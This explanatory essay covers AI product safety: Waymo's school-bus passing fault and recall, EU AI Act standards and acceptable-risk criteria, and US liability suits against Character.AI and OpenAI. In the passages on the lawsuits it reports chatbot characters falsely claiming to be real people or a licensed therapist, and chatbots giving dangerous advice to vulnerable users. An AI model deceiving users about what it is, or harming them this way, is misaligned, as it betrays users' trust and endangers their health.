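In Texas, as in other states, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta failed to remain stopped for one on 22 September 2025. A local television station broadcast a video. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, saw the news, reviewed footage from its own buses' cameras, and found that Waymo's cars had been passing its buses since the first week of classes in August.

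NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo found a software problem that could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the 20 August release until just before the 5 November release. Cars had therefore been driving with the fault for about a month before the Atlanta video and for two and a half months before Waymo first tried to correct it.

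On 5 November 2025 Waymo wrote to reassure the Austin school district about the company's software updates. The district recorded five more violations that month by Waymo cars passing its school buses. On 17 November Waymo told the district that it had fixed the problem, but on 1 December a Waymo car received the twentieth citation of the school year, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused. It filed a software recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

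The violations continued, reaching 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The four new ones came in about four weeks of school, compared with 20 in roughly the first fifteen weeks. The weekly rate had hardly changed, but the numbers are small, and nobody outside the company knows how many school buses its cars met in either period.

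At least one of the later cases had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the board that also investigates air crashes, describes what happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January. An empty Waymo approached a bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

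The computer had done the right thing until a person overruled it. ISO 26262 would be little help with this failure, since no part was faulty. UL 4600 covers remote staff, and a careful safety case would have included an estimate of how often they answer wrongly and an assessment of whether one wrong answer should be enough to move the car. The AECL engineers made a similar mistake when they assumed that every overdose had the same cause and that one repair would fix the problem. The NTSB was still investigating when it published these findings in March 2026.

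Five human drivers also passed the same bus that morning. Waymo has said that since the November update its cars handle school buses better than people do. That may be true, but checking it requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars had encountered. Waymo could have published that figure, and NHTSA could have required it to do so before closing the case.

### Do driverless cars crash less?

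The latest comparisons with human drivers still favour Waymo, as does the independent study described earlier. The company told The Independent that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians than human drivers. A study by its own researchers, covering 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, similarly found that such crashes were 92% less frequent. Loupia reported that Waymo claimed in September 2026 to have avoided 841 injuries, which comes to about three per million miles.

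Critics dispute the human crash rates that robotaxis are compared with. Waymo has to report even minor crashes, while many human drivers never tell the police about theirs. NHTSA has estimated that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so researchers often adjust the human rate upwards. If police records show three injury crashes per million miles and a robotaxi fleet has 0.8, the fleet looks 73% safer before the adjustment. Afterwards, the human rate becomes 3/0.68, or about 4.4, and the fleet looks 82% safer, so the adjustment enlarges an advantage the fleet already had.

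A study with the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims instead of police records. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo employees helped write that study too. Waymo also chooses where and in what weather its cars drive, so driving conditions can differ in ways that are hard to correct for. These figures don't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, which would take the hundreds of millions of miles calculated earlier.

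It is also hard to decide what to compare an individual crash with. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The crash is one of several incidents that Education Week (2026) links to school districts' concerns. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's own model of a human driver. Others might argue that an attentive human would have slowed down earlier on seeing a school at drop-off time.

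Waymo's cars very probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do in the same places. This is little evidence that other companies' cars are safe. Waymo's crash record also could not have revealed the school-bus fault, which was dangerous and affected 3,000 cars but caused no reported collision in Austin.

### What transferred and what didn't

Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for CEPA, a Washington policy institute, argues that governments should apply existing safety rules whether or not a product uses AI, and should not add special rules for AI as the EU has. He also argues that delaying AI products harms people, because a safer driver or a faster diagnosis saves lives. He is right about the aims of the law, since Texas did not need an AI statute to make it illegal for a Waymo to pass a stopped school bus. But the state enforces that law with citations, which are meant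 to change one driver's behavior, and Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses after twenty of them.

Of the practices used in product safety, defining what a product is for has carried over best to AI. A regulator can test a program that detects collapsed lungs because its purpose is clear, and Waymo's cars operate only in areas and conditions that the company has specified. The main weakness is that a maker can avoid review by describing its product as wellness advice or help for doctors.

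Reporting duties carried over to AI products, but they still start with an injury or a crash, as they did in the 1980s. A fleet of cars full of cameras could supply evidence of danger much sooner. A television station and a school district, not the required reports, revealed the school-bus fault. A duty to report serious traffic violations, along with the number of encounters in which they could have occurred, would have cost little to meet.

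Recalls have become much faster, since a company can update thousands of cars without towing any to a garage, but they have not become more reliable. Before it accepted AECL's repairs, the FDA demanded the final test results and an independent safety analysis. It found that the test form appeared to show the repair failing, because a technician had filled it in wrongly. For a software recall on the road, a regulator could ask for a demonstration instead. By the rule of three, 300 varied encounters with stopped buses without a violation would have shown a failure rate below about 1%, and a school district could have staged many of them in a car park.

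The one-time review and the comparison with an older product both transferred badly to AI. Change control plans are an attempt to replace the one-time review. The comparison tells a regulator little when neither product has good evidence behind it. Lawsuits may fill some of the gap. The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* explains that American courts shield makers from most product liability claims when the FDA has fully approved a device, but not when it has cleared one as equivalent to an older device. Makers of most AI devices can therefore still be sued.

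A simple circuit that could measure the beam and cut it off finally made the Therac-25 safe. This remedy is the hardest to copy because it relies on the hazard being a physical quantity. A car has a partial equivalent in that it can stay where it is when its systems give conflicting results, though stopping in the road has its own dangers. No circuit can detect that a program has overlooked a tumour, and the only safeguard is another reader of the scan, who might make the same mistake.

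## Can one set of standards cover many kinds of AI?

Medical-device and vehicle regulators each deal with one kind of product, but the European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, sets one list of requirements for programs that rank job applicants, mark exams, assess borrowers or keep workers away from moving machinery. One committee is writing the standards for all of them. This is the largest trial so far of whether product safety standards can govern AI. By October 2026, the effort had produced one standard with full legal effect, which covers how companies organise their work.

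### Short laws and long standards

European governments used to write technical details into legislation and could spend years negotiating over a single type of product. In 1985 they adopted a "New Approach". Since then, as the European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, product laws have contained only "essential requirements", and private standards bodies have supplied the detail. The process has five steps:

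1. Legislators say what a product must achieve, for example that a toy must not choke a child.
2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, to write a matching standard.
3. A committee of experts drafts it, the public comments, and the national bodies normally vote on the result.
4. The Commission compares the text with the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The text then has legal effect as a harmonised standard.
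5. A maker follows the standard, signs a declaration that its product meets the law, and puts the CE mark on it.

A maker that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission, this moves the burden of proof to the authorities, who must accept that the product meets the matching parts of the law unless they can show otherwise. A maker may prove compliance another way, but it then has to persuade an inspector without that presumption. For most products the CE mark is the maker's own claim of compliance, but an independent organisation must first check riskier ones, such as pacemakers.

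### How the AI Act copies the system

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, requires makers to be open about some others, and leaves most AI alone. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component in certain products that the EU already regulates, such as lifts, or if its use is on a list that includes hiring, education, credit, policing and border control.

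The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, choose suitable data, keep logs, give users instructions, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) points out that these requirements are vaguely worded. For example, people must be able to oversee a system "effectively", and the data must have "appropriate statistical properties". The law on air fryers is just as vague, but an air fryer's maker can look up a temperature limit in a standard.

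For most of the listed uses, including hiring, the Act relies on self-declaration, although these products have no established tests like those for air fryers. Self-declaration must also cover harms that appliance standards never had to cover, because the Act protects fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination as well as health and safety.

### The missing standards

Most of the dates below come from *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service. The June 2026 date comes from the Council of the EU (2026), and the date the first standard took effect comes from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation.

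| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the Act |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the extended deadline |
| June 2026 | Parliament and the Council agree to postpone the high-risk rules |
| 14 October 2026 | The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, takes effect |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules start for the listed uses (originally August 2026) |
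| 2 August 2028 | Rules start for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The postponement is in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). According to its preamble, compliance had become more burdensome than expected because standards and the member states' enforcement arrangements were late.

The delay seems more understandable when compared with ASME's first boiler code, which took four years to produce. That code covered one type of product, which engineers had been studying for most of a century. The Commission allowed 23 months for standards on ten subjects, and legislators did not finish the Act that the standards were meant to support until 14 of those months had passed. The drafts themselves also had problems. About a dozen officials reviewed all of them in February 2025 and found fault with the level of technical detail, the scope of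 the standards and the way they fitted together.

The Commission's ten subjects for standards are risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. EN 18286 covers quality management. On 21 October 2026 the Parliament's research service reported that standards for the rest were still in development, and the Commission appears not to have cited a second standard by early December. A company preparing for the rules of December 2027 therefore has about a year left, with a harmonised standard for only one of the ten subjects. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It points makers of those models to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

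### A hiring program under EN 18286

Suppose a company sells a program that scores job applications, and employers interview the applicants with the highest scores. *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists hiring among the high-risk uses that the new standard serves.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft released for public comment, defines quality as compliance with the AI Act. ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, also includes customers' expectations. The difference matters in hiring because the customers are employers and the people at risk are applicants. An employer might be satisfied with a fast program that marks down older applicants, but that program would be of poor quality under the draft's definition.

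The draft would have the company do roughly the following:

- **Before development:** identify the laws that apply, write a strategy for complying with them, give named people responsibility, and make sure that staff are competent.
- **During development:** plan each stage, manage the data, test whether the program meets its requirements, and document the results.
- **After sale:** monitor the program, control suppliers (such as the maker of a language model inside it), correct faults and report serious incidents.
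- **Throughout:** have senior managers review whether all this is working.

Two of these duties improve on rules for other products. American carmakers report crashes, but the Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If someone noticed illegal discrimination, the hiring company might therefore have to report it even though nobody was physically hurt.

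The other improvement is that the draft requires reassessment after a "substantial modification", the Act's term for a change that the maker did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the program's purpose. This works much like the FDA's change control plans. If the company has planned and assessed monthly retraining on new applications, it can continue, but it must reassess the program if it starts selling it to rank employees for redundancy. A duty to assess each change is meant to prevent mistakes like Boeing's redesign of MCAS.

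EN 18286 sets no minimum level of performance for the company's program. The draft defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and the company chooses both the purpose and the measurable objectives. The draft does not limit how many good candidates the program may overlook, or how much worse it may perform for women or disabled people. The law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes the draft as covering controls on governance, documentation, the product's life cycle and evidence. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the same general scope for the final version.

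The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards says that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. The draft of EN 18286 has clauses on both competence and resources. The committee had little choice, because the Act requires a quality management system, but the first standard to arrive is still a process standard of the kind the checklist discourages. It gives inspectors records to examine and a manager to question. The presumption of conformity it offers covers the company's management system but not the program's accuracy.

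### The maker chooses the acceptable risk

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026), also known as prEN 18228, deals more directly with the product. It went out for public comment in May 2026. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and sets out a sequence of steps for the maker that medical-device engineers would recognise.

A company that makes a hiring program starts with the program's intended purpose and its foreseeable misuse, whether accidental or deliberate. For example, an employer might reject every low scorer without reading the application. The company then looks for hazards, such as the program having learned to lower the scores of applicants with career gaps. If parents who took time off to raise children apply and the employer relies on the scores, the harm is that qualified people, more of them women than men, lose the chance of a job.

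Next, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm is and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company considers measures in the same order of preference used for machinery. It would first try to redesign the program so that career gaps don't affect the score. If that failed, it could add a safeguard, such as requiring a person to read a sample of rejected applications. As a last resort, it could warn employers about the problem. The company then tests whether the measures work, judges the remaining risk and monitors the program after sale.

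The draft requires makers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so whether a program passes can depend on the limit its maker chooses. Suppose the program shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women in testing, making the women's rate 0.7 of the men's. It would fail if the company had adopted the four-fifths ratio, which American guidelines introduced in 1978 as a warning sign of discrimination, because 0.7 is less than 0.8. The same result would pass at a competitor that had set its limit at two-thirds. Both companies would have a written, measurable criterion and a complete file.

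The competitor could still lose in court, because European equality law forbids indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it. But that law is older than the AI Act, and it helps only applicants who suspect discrimination and can obtain evidence of it. A safety standard is supposed to catch the problem before anyone has to sue.

ISO 14971, the equivalent standard for medical devices, also leaves makers to set their own criteria, but independent organisations examine the riskier devices before sale, and doctors can judge a maker's choice against decades of clinical results. The hiring company has no outside examiner and few past results to compare its own choice with.

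### Who should set the limits?

Pouget and Zuhdi found that standards writers were reluctant to set limits for risks to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked the expertise and authority. Consumer and digital-rights groups agreed, and wanted such decisions to stay with democratic institutions. But legislators left the details to the standards committee, which has so far left them to the companies, so nobody accountable to voters is making these decisions.

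Part of the reluctance comes from the difficulty of measuring violations of rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains fifty rights, and courts usually decide how serious a violation is, with answers that vary between countries. Even discrimination, which looks easy to count, has several measures that can conflict. For example, half of the men and a quarter of the women who apply for a job might be qualified. A program might shortlist 80% of the qualified people in each group, and 80% of the people it shortlists in each group might be qualified. It would treat men and women identically by those two measures, but it would shortlist 50% of the men and 25% of the women, a ratio of 0.5, which is well below the four-fifths test's threshold of 0.8.

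More precise engineering won't remove the conflict. Someone has to decide whether equal accuracy or equal selection matters more for this job, and whether the measure of "qualified" is sound. Obermeyer's study showed how much can depend on such a measure.

The European Commission can write exact technical standards, called "common specifications". Pouget and Zuhdi describe one for tests that diagnose infections such as HIV. It specifies how many experiments the maker must run, who should administer the test, which results to record and which thresholds to meet. They suggest that the Commission set similarly exact standards for protecting rights. For job evaluations, it might require an investigation if there is a persistent 20% gap in scores between groups. For access to medical care, it might set a much lower threshold.

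This resembles Levy and Perl's idea of an official failure limit and is probably the best way out of the deadlock. The figures would be crude, and companies would tune their programs to pass. But critics could see the figures, argue about them and get them changed, which they can't do with a criterion in a company's private file. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to write common specifications but might reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

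### Skipping the final vote

In October 2025, after two deadlines had passed, CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would give final comments on each draft before it went to public enquiry, when anyone can comment through a national standards body. If the enquiry went well, the national bodies would skip their final vote, and the committee would not deal with the public's comments until the next version of the standard. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

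A defender of this plan could point out that the boiler code and the airbag rule both improved through revision. A modest standard will produce evidence about what it misses once companies use it, which a better standard can't do while it is still in committee. Without any standard, each company has to guess what "appropriate statistical properties" means.

But those revisions drew on accidents that happened after the first version appeared, whereas comments from an enquiry are objections people have already made. Suppose a commenter points out that a clause lets the hiring company test its program only on people employers hired in the past, which would hide any bias against those they turned away. The committee would learn nothing new about that flaw by waiting a few years. Meanwhile, companies that followed the clause would get the presumption of conformity and build their testing around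 it, and changing that later would be slow and expensive, as Collingridge warned.

Two checks still offer some protection. The Commission has to review each standard before citing it, and if the European Parliament or a member state objects afterwards, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation. However, these checks test whether a standard satisfies the law, so a technically poor clause could still pass.

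The reason for hurrying has also weakened. When CEN and CENELEC took the decision, the rules for hiring programs were due in August 2026. Legislators have since added sixteen months, and a formal vote normally takes about two months. The first standard's schedule suggests that there is time for a vote. Its enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, and iTeh's catalogue of standards records a vote on formal approval that closed on 11 June 2026, less than eight months later.

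The committee can sensibly leave minor improvements to a second edition, but publishing a standard with known defects is hasty when there is time to fix them. To separate defects from minor improvements, the committee could resolve every objection that a clause falls short of the Act, and publish the remaining comments alongside the standard with a date for the revision.

### Who writes the standards?

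The experts come from JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued in *Bias baked in* (2025) that large technology companies were using the committee to write permissive standards that could greatly weaken the Act. The group drew on interviews with more than ten people involved in the work, social media and public documents. According to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (2025), it counted 143 committee members, about 55% of whom represented companies (54) or consultancies (24). Almost a quarter of those corporate representatives came from American companies.

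The Commission cites a different count, from a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members. Both counts could have been made in good faith. A self-employed consultant might appear as a consultancy in the first and an independent in the second, and people who care about diversity may have been keener to answer a questionnaire about it. Outsiders can't check which count is more accurate, because the membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission says it has no official statistics.

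It also argues that industry should be prominent, since companies have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. ASME's boiler committee likewise needed people who knew how to make boilers. Other interests do have some influence. A small-business association leads the working group responsible for the risk and quality management standards, and a trade-union representative chairs the group on inclusiveness. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

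Head counts don't measure influence well. Standards work takes years of meetings, and a company that would save money from a weak clause can pay an engineer to attend them all. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions' confederation €366,000, but those grants have to cover all kinds of standards, from toys to machinery. None of this proves that companies weakened EN 18286. Companies that dislike being measured have no reason to object to its emphasis on process, but that emphasis could equally be there because more specific requirements are hard to write.

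### Who can read them?

These claims are harder for the public to judge because it cannot watch the committee work. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the trade-union confederation ETUC publishes to open up the process, tells readers that every ongoing project is confidential. Members may not reveal who said what, or whom another member works for, without consent. Working documents stay within the participating organisations.

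Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but they may have to pay to read it. DIN, the German standards body, listed the 55-page draft of EN 18286 at €143.40. National standards bodies get part of their income from such sales. A high price can keep a draft from small companies and charities, much as a small print run kept the Franklin Institute's boiler report from people on the rivers.

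European courts have made finished standards easier to obtain. In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in March 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission reads the second ruling narrowly, which gives the public a right to the text only after the committee has finished debating it. The Commission argues that drafts, agendas and minutes can stay private because a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

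Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. In April 2026 she wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the court had not decided whether people have a right to see minutes and lists of participants. She considered the question significant because of the standards' legal status and possible effect on fundamental rights.

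The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her decision of 25 November 2026, in which she found no maladministration by the Commission. She found that it had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, meaningfully reviewed finished standards, and was working to involve more of civil society. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions.

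The complaint's accusation against the Commission failed, but its point about secrecy was largely valid. The complainant mainly wanted the Commission to apply the rules for its own expert groups. The Commission refused. Those rules exclude people with conflicts of interest, so they would exclude all AI companies. The Commission could still make the milder request that a committee publish its minutes and its members' employers, which would not require any of its engineers to leave.

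### Existing standards from ISO and NIST

Companies had other documents to follow while they waited. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes a management system for organisations that make or use AI, and private auditors issue certificates for it. The *AI Risk Management Framework*, published the same year by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary guidance that divides managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

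The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act but ruled it unsuitable because its purpose and idea of risk differ from the Act's. Such a management standard helps an organisation meet its own objectives. A company could reasonably treat a discrimination lawsuit as a small risk to its business, even if the discrimination were a disaster for the people it discriminated against. The draft risk standard explicitly excludes risks that organisations face.

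*EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), by the British standards body BSI, lists further gaps between ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act. The standard has no equivalent of the Act's duties to report serious incidents and communicate with the authorities, and companies can choose which of its data controls to apply. BSI earns money from standards, so it benefits when companies need a new one, but its comparison agrees with the Commission's.

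The European drafts give companies little more help than the NIST framework and the ISO standards on risk with the hardest question, which is how to decide what risk is acceptable. Pouget and Zuhdi complained in 2024 that the NIST and ISO documents left this decision to companies without meaningful guidance. The draft prEN 18228 adds an annex on setting criteria for fundamental rights, but the annex is advisory and the company still chooses. The European approach differs more in its legal force, since the AI Act makes risk management compulsory and allows authorities to inspect the results.

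### General standards and specific ones

European machinery standards show how one set of standards can cover very different products. The top layer, ISO 12100, explains how to assess and reduce risks for machines in general. The middle layer covers features that many machines share, such as guards and emergency stops. The lowest layer covers particular machines, such as circular saws, and contains most of the measurements. People who know saws have already specified how large a gap in a guard may be, so a saw maker rarely has to work it out from general principles.

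The AI standards so far belong to the top layer. EN 18286 and prEN 18228 can apply to both hiring programs and lift controllers because they concern the maker's working methods. Some of the unfinished standards, such as those on accuracy and robustness, may supply parts of the middle layer. They can't supply the bottom one, because an acceptable error rate for a job application can't be inferred from one for a lift. Pouget and Zuhdi recommend that standards bodies state which technologies and uses each AI standard covers, and that experts in each field adapt the general standards to it.

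Without first settling on a theory of fairness, a standard for hiring programs could require makers to report shortlisting rates for each group and to test their programs on pairs of applications that are identical except for a name or a career gap. If 3,000 varied pairs produced no change in who was shortlisted, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about one in 1,000 on the rate of such changes, for applications like those in the test. An inspector could repeat the test in an afternoon. A public authority would have to decide what rate to allow, and somebody would have to write similar tests for exams, loans and every other use on the Act's list. Machinery experts needed decades to write the bottom layer of their standards, for products that changed much more slowly than AI systems.

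## Does the law treat a chatbot as a product?

Europe's AI Act covers a hiring program because of what employers use it for, but under most older safety law, the first question is whether the thing that did the damage is a product. A chatbot has something in common with a toaster, which is a product, but also with a newspaper's health tip and a doctor's advice, which are not.

The answer matters because the duties to test a design and keep a technical file fall on people who make products. Inspectors who can remove a product from sale often have no such power over a service. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission, for example, has authority over consumer "articles", a word that fits a talking bear much better than a website. People injured by a product can also usually claim from its maker without proving carelessness, whereas claims over a bad service generally require that proof.

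### Fault and strict liability

Suppose a man with epilepsy asks a chatbot how to stop taking his medicine. It gives him a schedule that cuts the dose too quickly, and he has a seizure and is badly hurt. (A real case resembles this one. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that a woman's parents blame her death on a schedule from ChatGPT.)

If the law requires fault, the man must prove that the developer was careless, for instance by showing that it never tested the chatbot on questions about medicines when its competitors did. A developer that had run thousands of such tests and found nothing wrong would have a good defence. Under strict liability, the man must prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused his injury, however careful the developer was.

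Most of the argument is then about whether the product is defective. A product has a design defect if its design is more dangerous than it should be. American courts use two tests, depending on the state. In some, they ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. In others, they weigh the risk against the cost of a safer design. Suppose the developer could make the chatbot send anyone who asks about stopping a prescription to a pharmacist. Each year, this would cost $3 million, including the nuisance to people with harmless questions, and prevent ten injuries costing $1 million each. Under the second test, the design without this change is defective, because the change costs less than the $10 million in injuries it would prevent. If it prevented only two injuries, the original design would pass. The second test brings back much of the fault rule, since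 courts must consider what a sensible developer would have built.

A failure to warn is a separate defect. The man would have to show that the maker failed to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about, and that a proper warning would have prevented the harm. A notice under the chat box that the chatbot can make mistakes is probably too vague to warn him that it gets doses wrong.

The law sets no numerical threshold for either kind of defect. A kettle that explodes is defective even if a million others are fine, because it differs from the maker's own design. Every user of a chatbot talks to a copy of the same model, so no single copy differs from the rest. A court therefore has to judge the model as a whole and decide whether one dangerous answer in a million is acceptable. The committee writing Europe's AI standards has so far left that decision to companies.

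### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The main American ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), concerns Character.AI, an app for chatting with artificial characters. Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to decide whether the case could go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true.

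According to those allegations, Sewell began using the app in April 2023, when it was rated suitable for children of twelve. He talked mostly to characters imitating figures from *Game of Thrones*, and the conversations became romantic and sexual. Many characters insisted they were real people when users asked, and one he used claimed to be a licensed therapist. He withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. His actual therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media. He died in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

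The company argued that its app was a service. Florida's courts have no fixed definition of a product, so the judge, Anne Conway, looked at earlier cases. Courts had generally refused to treat ideas as products, for example when a mother blamed a video game for her son's stabbing. But a Florida court had accepted that the app of the taxi company Lyft was a product, in a case alleging that it had distracted a driver. Conway applied the same distinction to Garcia's complaint, treating the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia's complaints about design included the lack of an age check or any way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms.

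The line between design and expression is easier to draw for Lyft, because an app can distract a driver regardless of the words on the screen. An age check is also plainly part of a design. But suppose a chatbot character tells a despairing child that it loves them. Nobody wrote that sentence, though engineers trained the model that produced it. A plaintiff will call the training a design choice, and the company will call the sentence expression. The ruling leaves this question open, which matters a great deal because most of the ways a chatbot can hurt someone involve words.

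The company's other main defence was free speech. Conway accepted that it could rely on its users' constitutional right to receive speech. But she found it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and said she was "not prepared" to hold at this stage that they are. She drew on an opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being makes any expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts to remove.

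FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from a free speech organisation, calls this analysis cursory. The criticism has some force, because a reader's interest in a text doesn't obviously depend on who or what wrote it, and a company that had to pay for every harmful sentence would probably block many harmless ones. The free speech argument is much weaker against age checks and warnings, which don't change what the chatbot says.

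Conway also let Garcia pursue claims of negligence and failure to warn, as well as a claim that Google had helped Character Technologies distribute a defective product. Google had supplied the computing power and, according to Garcia, knew about the dangers from its own research.

No jury decided whether the app was defective. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN story published by Egypt Independent. No appeal court has reviewed the ruling, and other judges don't have to follow it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that early victories like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

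### The cases against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a California court that August. They claim strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, as well as negligence. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam had violated its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than a hundred times to seek help.

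Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still say something dangerous the next time. The misuse defence depends on whether OpenAI should have expected the misuse, and a company with hundreds of millions of users should expect some teenagers to test its limits. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided in the Raine case whether ChatGPT is a product.

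Meanwhile the number of cases has grown. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but largely identical suits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), many of the accusations echo those that Meta settled in August over its social media apps. On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

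OpenAI also faces a suit in Florida over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's answer that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. This is a defence against a claim of fault. Under strict liability, the plaintiff would not have to show that OpenAI could foresee this particular crime, but she would still have to identify a defect and prove that it led to the shooting.

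Since January 2026, California has barred companies from defending themselves by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Another California law that took effect the same day requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further and define AI systems as products nationwide.

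### Claims against a bankrupt company

Winning a ruling is of limited use if the defendant can't pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The company had also spent far more on computing than it earned, so the lawsuits were probably not the main cause.

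In American law, a bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims become creditors and must file their claims by a deadline. They usually rank behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, and share what is left with the company's other creditors.

Character.AI may have little money left to pay claims. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. Smirks and Pangs, the winning bidder for the app, offered $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's technology. The two sales total less than $45 million before legal and banking fees. Insurance might pay some of the claims.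 The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that a judge will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

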